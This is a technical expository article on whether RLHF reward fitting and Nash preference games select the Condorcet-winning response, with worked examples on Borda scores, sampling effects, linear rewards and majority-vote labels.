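# When RLHF and Nash preference games choose the Condorcet-winning response

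## What is a Condorcet-winning response, and what do the two methods optimize?

Developers train large language models partly on human comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, and a training procedure uses many such choices to change how often the model gives each answer. These labelers, or annotators, often disagree, so the procedure also determines whose preferences prevail, whether or not anyone intended this. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers a standard for part of this problem. If one option is preferred by a majority to each of the others in head-to-head comparison, it should win. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet. When the options are a language model's answers, the winner is a Condorcet-winning response.

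Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) are two families of training methods that start from the same comparisons. RLHF converts the comparisons into a numerical score for each response, then trains the model toward high scores. NLHF instead trains the model toward the equilibrium of a game between two models, without using a score. Each model's payoff in the game is the probability that labelers prefer its response to the other's. The two methods can favor different responses even with unlimited, noiseless data.

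### Preferences, winners and cycles

For a given prompt, P(y ≻ y') is the share of the labeler population that prefers response y to response y'. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) interpret this as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y. An indifferent labeler counts as one half for each response, so P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 and P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. This convention also suits the data because, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, indifferent people who must choose split evenly if they choose at random.

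A response here is a whole text, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the set of alternatives to be every possible text up to some maximum length. This set is finite but enormous, and each paraphrase of an answer is a separate alternative. A policy π is a probability distribution over this set, and π(y) is the probability that the model produces exactly the text y.

A response y* is the Condorcet winner if P(y* ≻ y) > 1/2 for every other response y. There can be only one, since two winners would each have to be preferred to the other by more than half of the labelers. The margin δ is the smallest value of P(y* ≻ y) − 1/2 over all other responses y, so it measures how narrowly y* wins its closest comparison.

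A response can be the Condorcet winner without being most people's first choice. Suppose that, of five labelers, two rank a first, c second and b third, two rank b first, c second and a third, and one ranks c first. Then c beats both a and b by three to two, although only one labeler ranks it first. A response that a majority ranks first is always the Condorcet winner.

Sometimes no response is a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) restates the classic example for language models. A third of the population ranks y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, a third y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1, and a third y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. Two thirds then prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. This is a Condorcet cycle, a chain of responses in which a majority prefers each to the next and the last to the first. The cycle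 arises only from combining the rankings, since each labeler's own ranking is consistent.

If there are no ties, the absence of a Condorcet winner implies a cycle. Every response then loses to some other response, and because the set is finite, repeatedly moving from a response to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier one. But a cycle among some responses does not rule out a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give a four-response case in which y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle while y4 beats them with 53, 52 and 51 percent.

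A method is Condorcet-consistent if it gives the Condorcet winner probability 1 whenever one exists. The definition does not restrict what the method does when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Five labelers, three responses

Liu and colleagues also give a small example that distinguishes the two training methods. Five labelers rank three responses. Two rank them y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, and the other three rank them y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. The table below shows the share of labelers who prefer each row response to each column response.

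| P(y ≻ y') | y' = y1 | y' = y2 | y' = y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = y1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| y = y2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| y = y3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Three of five labelers prefer y3 to both y1 and y2, so y3 is the Condorcet winner with margin δ = 0.1. The majority order is y3, then y1, then y2, with no cycle. All five labelers prefer y1 to y2, and this unanimous preference on a pair that excludes the winner leads reward fitting to choose y1. The unregularized preference game chooses y3. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same five rankings with colors instead of responses (red for y1, green for y2, blue for y3).

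### RLHF: fit a reward, then maximize it

The first stage of RLHF rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a single number, the reward r(y), and assumes that

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward is preferred about 73 percent of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

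Training then looks for the rewards under which the observed choices are most likely. Writing y_w for the response a labeler chose and y_l for the one the labeler passed over, it maximizes the log-likelihood

L(r) = Σ log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

with the sum running over all recorded comparisons. As the data grow, the labelers' individual identities wash out and only the shares remain: each pair contributes log σ(r(y) − r(y')) with weight P(y ≻ y') and log σ(r(y') − r(y)) with weight P(y' ≻ y), in proportion to how often the pair came up. A 60–40 split enters this formula in the same way whether five people hold firm and opposite views or one person wavers. Halpern and colleagues make this the center of their criticism. The usual reading of the model treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment, and where people really do disagree, fitting the reward is already a way of aggregating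 their preferences.

The second stage trains the policy against the fitted reward:

maximize over π: E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second keeps π near the reference model π_ref, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference model seldom produces. The KL strength τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. At τ = 0 only reward counts, and an unrestricted policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response if there is just one. As τ grows without limit, the policy approaches π_ref.

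Papers define β differently, which can cause mistakes. Halpern and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, whereas *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses β for the weight itself.

Some methods merge the two stages. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still assumes a Bradley–Terry reward, so *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) places it in the reward-based branch.

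Both formulas are for a single prompt. In practice the objective averages over many prompts, but if the policy can be any distribution, the best choice for one prompt does not constrain the choice for another. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it cannot always reach that optimum. The theory leaves out this limitation to isolate what the objective itself rewards.

### NLHF: a game between two policies

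Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward with a preference model, a network that takes two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y') directly. Since it never has to compress a response into one number, it can represent a cycle, which no set of rewards can. The preference extends from single responses to policies by averaging:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y').

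In the five-labeler example, suppose π produces y1 half the time and y3 the other half, while π' always produces y1. Then P(π ≻ π') = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, so π wins slightly more often than it loses.

The training objective is

max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

One player picks a policy π to maximize its win rate against the opponent's policy π', and the opponent picks π' to minimize that win rate. The two players' payoffs always sum to 1, so a solution is a policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, two players who both use such a policy are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing policy alone. This policy is the Nash solution of the preference game.

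As in RLHF, a penalty usually comes on top. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it. The preference model may be accurate only on the kind of response that the reference model produces, and developers may want the result to stay close to a model they already know to be safe. The game becomes

max over π, min over π' of [ P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(π' ‖ π_ref) ].

The KL terms have opposite signs because the player choosing π maximizes the objective and the player choosing π' minimizes it. Each term therefore penalizes one player for moving away from π_ref. Munos and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium for any τ above zero. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* explains that the equilibrium is unique because the KL terms make the objective strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π'.

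The same value of τ affects the two methods differently because their rewards and payoffs are on different scales. Under Bradley–Terry, a 60–40 preference between two responses is a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. In the game, the same preference is a payoff 0.1 above an even chance. Rewards have no upper limit, while the game's payoff stays between 0 and 1, so a penalty that is small relative to rewards can be large relative to the game's payoff.

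### From Condorcet to language models

Condorcet set out his view of majority comparison in a 1785 essay. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favored ranking each option by how well it does on average against the others, and RLHF is closer to Borda's rule. A response's Borda score here is the probability that labelers prefer it to a response drawn at random from the comparison distribution, which supplies the candidates that labelers compare.

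The game-theoretic approach starts with cases where no single option beats all others, so there is no Condorcet winner. A lottery over the options might still match or beat each of them on average, and such a lottery is called maximal. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Economists and mathematicians rediscovered versions of it several times in the following decades. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, define it using majority margins. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, and a lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every option is at least zero.

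Computer scientists arrived at the same object through work on search engines. In the dueling-bandits problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions, for instance two rankings of web pages, and observes only which one a user prefers. Earlier work mostly assumed that some action beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) thought this assumption too strong. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, they proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomized choice that wins with probability at least 1/2 against every action. Such a choice always exists, and it coincides with the Condorcet winner when there is one.

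These definitions differ only in scale. Dividing a majority margin by the number of voters gives 2P(x ≻ y) − 1, so an expected margin of at least zero is the same condition as an expected P of at least 1/2. A solution to the unregularized preference game must satisfy this same condition. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues first circulated in 2023, in effect trains a language model toward a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved the equivalence.

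### How much probability must the winner get?

Social choice theorists usually ask which option a rule selects. But a trained language model assigns probabilities to texts, and those probabilities depend on the KL strength τ, so the claim that a method "finds the Condorcet winner" can mean several things. The symbol π_τ denotes the policy that a method produces at strength τ.

The strictest reading requires the policy to put all its probability on the winner, π_τ(y*) = 1, at the fixed τ the developer uses. For τ = 0, *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines Condorcet consistency this way, requiring the Nash solution to be unique and to be the Condorcet winner. Brandl and Brandt likewise require a consistent rule to return only the winner. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) required only that the winner be among the lotteries a rule returns,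 so the rule could also return lotteries that give the winner less than full probability.

A weaker claim is that π_τ(y*) approaches 1 as τ approaches 0. This means that for any probability below 1, a small enough penalty gives y* at least that probability, but it doesn't establish the probability at a given τ. How small the penalty must be may depend on the margin and the reference model. Liu and colleagues work in this small-τ regime because, they say, τ is typically small in practice, and they drop the KL terms from their analysis of the game. Maura-Rivero and colleagues state explicitly that probabilities near 1 in RLHF require a negligible penalty. With a larger penalty, they observe, the result lies somewhere between the pretrained model and the response with the highest win rate.

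The weakest claim is that y* is the most probable response, meaning that π_τ(y*) exceeds π_τ(y) for every other y. This always holds when y* has probability above one half, but it can also hold when that probability is tiny. If one of 1,000 possible responses has probability 0.2 percent and the rest share the remainder equally, that response is about twice as likely as any other, yet a user who samples from the model will almost never see it. When the alternatives are whole texts, there are far more than 1,000 of them.

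## When does a Bradley–Terry reward rank the Condorcet winner first?

With no KL penalty, RLHF puts all probability on the Condorcet winner exactly when the Bradley–Terry fit gives that response the highest reward. A KL penalty changes the response probabilities but not the rewards, so the reward ranking depends only on the fit.

### Preferences that follow the model

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward r, a majority prefers y to y' exactly when y has the higher reward. The response with the highest reward therefore beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove this and conclude that, as the penalty goes to zero, RLHF and the preference game reach the same response in this case.

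The fit also recovers the true rewards. For each pair, the expected log-likelihood is largest when the fitted probability equals the true share, and in this case one set of rewards achieves that for every pair. How often each pair is compared doesn't matter, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

But the Bradley–Terry model places a strict condition on the sizes of the majorities. If 60 percent of labelers prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C, the odds must multiply, so 69.2 percent must prefer A to C. A share of 60 or 80 percent would contradict the model, even though the majority order would be the same.

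A weaker requirement is that the reward order each pair of responses as the majority does. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The five-labeler example has no cycle, so rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for y3, y1 and y2 would match every majority. Maximum likelihood produces a different order because it fits the size of each majority as well as its direction.

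### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Let D be the comparison distribution, and suppose that each comparison shows a labeler two responses drawn independently from D. Suppose also that the data are unlimited and that every response can have any reward. The average log-likelihood is then

L(r) = Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The reward r(y) appears both in the terms where y wins and in those where it loses. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and collecting the terms gives

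∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) Σ_z D(z) [P(y ≻ z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))].

At the maximum this is zero for every response that D can produce, so

Σ_z D(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, written B(y). The right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)). The function f is strictly increasing and the same for every response, so B(y) > B(y') exactly when r(y) > r(y'). This is the theorem as Halpern and colleagues state and prove it.

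The proof assumes that the rewards that maximize the likelihood are finite. This assumption fails if the labelers unanimously prefer every response in some group to every response outside it, because widening the reward gap between the two groups always raises the likelihood. In all other cases, finite rewards maximize the likelihood.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently, as did Lester Ford, but these early authors assumed that the shares came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues published the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, accordingly describe unregularized RLHF as the maximal Borda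 rule, which always picks the option with the highest Borda score. They use the classical score, where a response earns a point for each response ranked below it. This gives the same order as B when D is uniform, but not in general. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that preference learning can amount to a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

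The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate. It can get individual pairs wrong, including which response the majority prefers, as long as each response's errors cancel across its pairs.

*Distributional Preference Learning* describes what one labeler contributes to this average. The Borda count replaces the labeler's utility for a response with the fraction of alternatives that the labeler ranks below it. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. In one of the paper's examples, the fit gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Majority comparison also discards the number of alternatives a labeler places between two responses, which is why the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can differ.

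### The fitted rewards of the five labelers

With uniform sampling, each response's Borda score in the running example is the average of its row in the table of shares, including the 0.5 against itself. The scores are 0.633 for y1, 0.567 for y3 and 0.300 for y2, so the Condorcet winner, y3, comes second.

Solving the first-order conditions numerically gives y1 a reward about 0.305 higher than y3's and 1.546 higher than y2's. These rewards imply the following shares.

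| Comparison | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| y1 over y3 | 0.400 | 0.576 |
| y3 over y2 | 0.600 | 0.776 |

Every fitted share is off by 0.176. The fit understates how often y1 beats y2 and overstates how often y1 beats y3 by the same amount, so y1's average is correct. The same holds for the other two responses. But the fit turns a 60–40 majority for y3 over y1 into a majority of about 58–42 for y1.

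The unregularized optimum therefore puts all its probability on y1, so RLHF is not Condorcet-consistent. Liu and colleagues explain the outcome by average rank, which is 1.6 for y1 and 1.8 for y3. No labeler ranks y1 last, while two rank y3 last. Halpern and colleagues regard this as typical of Borda, which favors broadly acceptable compromises over responses backed by a narrower majority. They add that the usual complaint about Borda is that it also favors bland responses.

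The training loss is almost as low for a reward model that ranks the Condorcet winner first as for the best-fitting one, which doesn't. Among rewards that place y3 at least as high as y1, the best fit ties the two and puts both log 4, or about 1.386, above y2. This constraint raises the average loss per comparison (the negative log-likelihood) from 0.560 to 0.565, an increase of less than 1 percent.

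### Which responses the labelers compare

The Borda score depends on D, so the developer's choice of which responses to compare can change the fitted ranking without any labeler changing their mind. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities with which D produces y1, y2 and y3. Then

B(y3) − B(y1) = 0.1 p1 − 0.4 p2 + 0.1 p3 = 0.1 − 0.5 p2.

This is positive exactly when y2 makes up less than 20 percent of the sampled responses (p2 < 0.2). The Condorcet winner then ranks first. It ties with y1 at 20 percent and ranks second above that. How the remaining probability is split between y1 and y3 does not affect their order. Under uniform sampling, y2 makes up one third of the responses, so the Condorcet winner ranks second.

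Although y2 loses to both of the other responses, it strongly affects the ranking because y1 beats it 100 percent of the time and y3 beats it only 60 percent of the time. This gives y1 a win-rate advantage of 0.4 over y3 when the opponent is y2, four times the 0.1 advantage that y3 has over y1 when the opponent is either y1 or y3.

With language models, this threshold is easy to cross by accident. The compared responses usually come from a model, which can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the pool holds four paraphrases of answer y1, one text giving y2 and one giving y3, all equally likely, and that labelers are indifferent between paraphrases. Then y2 makes up one sixth of the pool, and y3 gets the highest reward. Adding a second text that gives y2 raises its share to two sevenths, and the y1 texts then get a higher reward than y3.

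Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for this sensitivity by Procaccia and coauthors, who weight each response by how much of the response space is closer to it than to any other response. Near-copies then share a weight. This makes the rewards stable, but the first-order condition still leads to a Borda ranking, with the new weights in place of D. If the three answers in the example occupy regions of equal size, y2 again has weight one third and y1 still ranks first.

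A different sampling scheme, in which every comparison included the Condorcet winner y*, would avoid the problem. The likelihood would split into separate terms, one for each rival y, and the fit could match all of them exactly with r(y*) − r(y) = log[P(y* ≻ y) / P(y ≻ y*)], which is always positive. A developer who could arrange this would already know the winner, but the example shows that the errors come from comparisons among the losing responses.

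### Conditions that put the winner first

For a Condorcet winner y* and a rival y, the gap in Borda score is

B(y*) − B(y) = Σ_z D(z) [P(y* ≻ z) − P(y ≻ z)].

The terms for z = y* and z = y are both positive, since each equals P(y* ≻ y) − 1/2. If no other term is negative, y* outranks y under every sampling distribution D that includes both. If some response z loses more often to y than to y*, then y outranks y* when D samples z often enough. So y* ranks first regardless of D exactly when it does at least as well as each rival against every third response.

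Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this. It requires that whenever P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z) are both at least 1/2, P(x ≻ z) is at least as large as each of them. Let y* be the Condorcet winner, y another response, and z any third response. If P(y ≻ z) is at least 1/2, then y* beats y and y at least ties with z, so the condition gives P(y* ≻ z) ≥ P(y ≻ z). If P(y ≻ z) is below 1/2, then P(y* ≻ z) is larger because y* beats every other response.

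Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy the condition because the reward gap from x to z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z. Many preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can match exactly also satisfy it. The running example violates it. There, 60 percent prefer y3 to y1 and everyone prefers y1 to y2, so the condition requires everyone to prefer y3 to y2, but only 60 percent do.

Large majorities can make up for a failure of transitivity. Let q = D(y*) + D(y) be the probability that a sampled response is one of the two in question, and recall that δ is the winner's margin. In the sum above, the terms for y* and y contribute at least qδ. For any other z, the winner's share is at least 1/2 + δ and the rival's is at most 1, so these terms together subtract at most (1 − q)(1/2 − δ). Hence

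B(y*) − B(y) ≥ δ − (1 − q)/2,

and y* outranks y whenever δ is more than half the probability of drawing some other response. With δ = 0.1, this is the 20 percent threshold again.

Under uniform sampling of n responses, 1 − q equals (n − 2)/n, so the winner is guaranteed to rank first if it beats every rival with a majority above 1 − 1/n. No lower threshold works in general. If a share m of labelers rank y* first and y second, and the rest rank y first and y* last, then y* averages m(n − 1) classical Borda points and y averages n − 1 − m, so y* is ahead only if m > 1 − 1/n. The five labelers are an example with n = 3 and m = 0.6, which is below the required two thirds. The threshold is 90 percent for ten responses and 99.9 percent for a thousand, so the guarantee has little practical use when the alternatives are whole texts.

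Even without extra assumptions, the Condorcet winner can never have the lowest reward. It scores 1/2 against itself and more than 1/2 against every other response, so its Borda score is above 1/2. The average Borda score under D is 1/2, because P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) sum to 1. Some other response must therefore have a Borda score below 1/2, and so a lower reward than the winner.

The Condorcet winner can have the second-lowest Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose there are ten responses, sampled uniformly. 51 percent of labelers rank y* first, then eight middling responses, then a poor response w. The other 49 percent rank the eight first, w ninth and y* tenth. In each group, half the labelers list the eight in one order and half in the reverse order. The Borda score is 0.509 for y*, 0.549 for each of the eight and 0.099 for w, so y* ranks ninth in reward even though a majority prefers it to each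 of the other responses.

### When the reward model is not free to score each response

The analysis so far assumed that each response could receive any reward. A real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so changing the reward of one response changes the rewards of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show how this restriction can affect the fit. In its model, each response y has a fixed feature vector x_y, such as an embedding from a pretrained network, and training chooses only a vector θ in the linear reward r(y) = ⟨θ, x_y⟩.

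Ge and colleagues test two requirements. Pareto optimality means that a response all labelers prefer to another gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency means that the reward reproduces the full majority ranking whenever that ranking exists and some linear reward can express it. Bradley–Terry fitting with free rewards always satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting with linear rewards can fail both requirements, as can any rule in a broad family that minimizes a convex loss. These failures occur even when every pair is compared equally often. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the published proof contains a wrong value of θ, but that correcting it establishes the theorem.

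Pairwise majority consistency concerns the whole ranking, so violating it doesn't by itself mean that the Condorcet winner loses first place. A small variation on the construction of Ge and colleagues shows that the winner can lose first place too. Let a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of labelers score responses by the sum of the two features, which gives a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rest score them by the negative of the first feature, which gives the reverse. The best rewards for these three are evenly spaced, with b halfway between a and c. With these features, the only θ that produces even spacing is (t, 0) for some t > 0, which gives the second feature no weight.

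Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, shifted by a tiny amount ε in the direction (−1, 2). Both groups of labelers prefer each copy to its original. The copy a' therefore beats a unanimously, and it beats the other four responses by a majority, so it is the Condorcet winner. Adding the copies repeats each of the old comparisons four times, almost unchanged, so for small enough ε the fitted θ stays close to (t, 0). That reward decreases in the direction of the shift, so it ranks a above a'. With uniform sampling and a separate free reward for each of the six responses, a' would have come first. The linear reward θ = (1, 1) also ranks a' first, but it does not minimize the loss.

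Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute such failures to a limit on the size of θ. This limit arises because, when labelers disagree, the loss penalizes large reward differences in either direction. Comparisons that are common, or that involve responses far apart in feature space, then have the most influence on the direction of θ, while a unanimous preference between two very similar responses has hardly any influence.

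The features can also make a correct ranking impossible. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three responses at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward must either rise or fall along the line, so it can produce only two of the six strict rankings. If the running example's y3 were in the middle, no amount of data could rank it first. But with y3 at 0, y1 at 1 and y2 at 2, the best linear fit raises the reward by about 0.576 at each step toward y3. It therefore happens to rank y3, the Condorcet winner, first, although the unrestricted fit does not.

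Making the reward model more flexible doesn't restore the general guarantees. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, with only two features and three labelers. They extend the Pareto optimality result to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable bounds on the parameters. These theorems do not show that the Condorcet winner usually loses. In the polynomial construction, the reversal affects the two lowest-ranked responses, so the winner stays first.

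Changing the data partly helps. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality in an idealized setting where the compared responses differ by equal distances in uniformly distributed directions. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even then. Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and compute the smallest total correction that satisfies both requirements. One version of their program also guarantees that any Condorcet winner comes first. Because the corrections exist only for responses in the data, a second method balances the size of the corrections against the errors of the linear part, which can score new text. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this method produced 16 percent fewer total violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

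In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how detailed a reward model's features should be. They split the model's excess loss, its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the shares, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features fail to tell apart. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the features capture but no single reward can fit. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing more cycles. In experiments on synthetic comparisons, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

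The minimum loss at an intermediate level of detail presumably reflects how the rewards were fitted, not a limit on what a detailed reward model can achieve. If finer features keep every distinction that coarser ones made, they can still represent every reward the coarser ones could, so the lowest attainable loss cannot go up.

The loss is a poor indicator of whether the reward ranks the Condorcet winner first. In the running example, features that distinguish all three responses have no embedding loss. Their excess loss averages 0.111 per comparison, all of it agreement cost, even though there is no cycle. Features that cannot distinguish y1 from y2 raise the excess loss to 0.231 because they hide a unanimous preference between the two. But the only comparison left is then y3 against the merged pair, which y3 wins by 60 to 40, so this fit ranks the Condorcet winner, y3, first, while the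 fit with the lower loss does not.

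## Do single labels or majority votes repair reward fitting?

In the running example, y1 outranks the Condorcet winner because of its unanimous win over y2. If each comparison counted only as a win or a loss, y1 would lose this advantage. A developer can collect such data by asking one labeler about each pair, or by asking several and keeping only the majority's choice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that under either scheme reward fitting ranks a Condorcet winner first. They offer the single-label result as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite failing most of the standard requirements of social choice theory. They support this explanation with theorems but no experiments.

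### From percentages to wins

The argument reuses the first-order condition behind the Borda ranking. Suppose the data compare every pair of n responses equally often, and every share is 0 or 1. Let w(y) be the number of rivals that y beats. The condition becomes

w(y) = Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)),

so a response with more wins gets a higher reward. This is the ranking of the Copeland rule, which scores each option by the number of pairwise majority contests it wins. A Condorcet winner wins all n − 1 of its contests and every other response loses at least one, so the winner comes first.

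The first of Xiao and colleagues' two consistency theorems assumes that exactly one labeler compares each pair of distinct responses. Different labelers may judge different pairs, and even a single labeler's choices may form a cycle. Under this assumption, ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Condorcet consistency (here meaning that the Condorcet winner gets the top reward) and pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality.

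The second theorem assumes that every labeler ranks all the responses without ties. The developer replaces the labels on each pair with one label for the majority's choice and solves

minimize over r: −Σ_{y≠y'} 1[P(y ≻ y') > 1/2] log σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The result satisfies Condorcet consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality. It also ranks first any response that more than half of the labelers rank first. Xiao and colleagues call this method Copeland RLHF.

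For the five labelers, majority labels give y3 two wins, y1 one and y2 none, which puts the Condorcet winner on top.

The proof has a gap when a Condorcet winner y* exists. The winner has w(y*) = n − 1, but each of the n − 1 terms on the right side is below 1, so no finite rewards satisfy the condition. The conclusion still holds in the limit. The winner's reward appears only in comparisons that it wins, so raising it always lowers the loss, and the loss approaches its minimum only as the winner's lead over every rival grows without bound. This argument doesn't depend on how often the data include each pair, as long as they compare the winner with every rival, so the 20 percent limit on y2's share of the sampled responses no longer applies.

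A small penalty on large rewards also closes the gap. Adding (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, with λ > 0, changes the condition to

w(y) + 1/2 = λ r(y) + Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum now includes z = y, which contributes the extra 1/2. A finite solution exists, and the right side is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response. The rewards again follow the number of wins, provided the data compare all pairs equally often.

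### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues define P(y ≻ y') as the proportion of recorded comparisons between y and y' that y wins. With one comparison per pair, that proportion is 0 or 1, and the "majority" is one person's choice. The first theorem therefore concerns the Condorcet winner in the labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner in the population.

Suppose a developer in the running example draws one labeler at random for each pair, independently of the other pairs. Everyone prefers y1 to y2, so only the labels for the two comparisons with y3 can vary.

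| Labels | Probability | Highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| y3 beats y1 and y2 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | y3 |
| y1 beats y2 and y3 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | y1 |
| y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y1 | 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | all three tie |

So the reward model ranks y1 first slightly more often than it ranks the population's Condorcet winner first. The last row also shows why Pareto optimality fails, because y1 and y2 get equal rewards even though all five labelers prefer y1 to y2.

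The Condorcet winner is less likely to win every labeled comparison when there are more responses. If it beats each rival by 60 to 40, the probability is 0.6 to the power n − 1 for n responses, which is 21.6 percent for four responses and 1.7 percent for nine. Labelers saw between four and nine responses per prompt in a procedure that Xiao and colleagues quote from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. For an even chance of winning every comparison, the Condorcet winner would need about 79 percent support against each of three rivals, or 92 percent against each of eight.

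In that procedure, however, labelers ranked the responses. If one person ranks all of them, the labels never form a cycle, and their Condorcet winner is that person's favorite. In the running example, this would be y3 with probability 0.6 and y1 with probability 0.4. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship, and it does not favor the Condorcet winner among all labelers. In the earlier example, c beats a and b but only one labeler in five ranks it first, so c would be chosen 20 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues allow for cycles because, to their knowledge, nothing requires a labeler to give a strict ranking.

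### Labels on many similar prompts

The single-label theorem treats each prompt separately and lets each response's reward take any value. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, a real reward model must generalize from the labeled prompts, responses and annotators to new prompts, new responses and a broader population. To do so, it has to give similar rewards in similar cases.

Suppose N prompts are so alike that the model gives corresponding responses the same rewards, and one randomly drawn labeler judges each pair on each prompt. The likelihood is then the same as if N people had judged a single prompt. As N grows, the label proportions approach the population shares and the fit returns to the Borda ranking.

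In the running example, suppose y3 wins A of its N comparisons with y1 and C of its N comparisons with y2, for a total of A + C wins. y1 has N wins over y2 and N − A over y3, for a total of 2N − A. So y3, the Condorcet winner, ranks first when 2A + C > 2N. The left side averages only 1.8N, so y3 becomes less likely to rank first as N grows.

| Similar prompts | y3 ranks first | y1 ranks first |
|---|---|---|
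| 1 | 36% | 40% |
| 10 | 24% | 66% |
| 100 | about 3% | about 96% |

Dong and colleagues prove a related result for responses to the same prompt. A reward built on shared features fits win rates averaged over responses with identical features. The calculation above averages over prompts in the same way.

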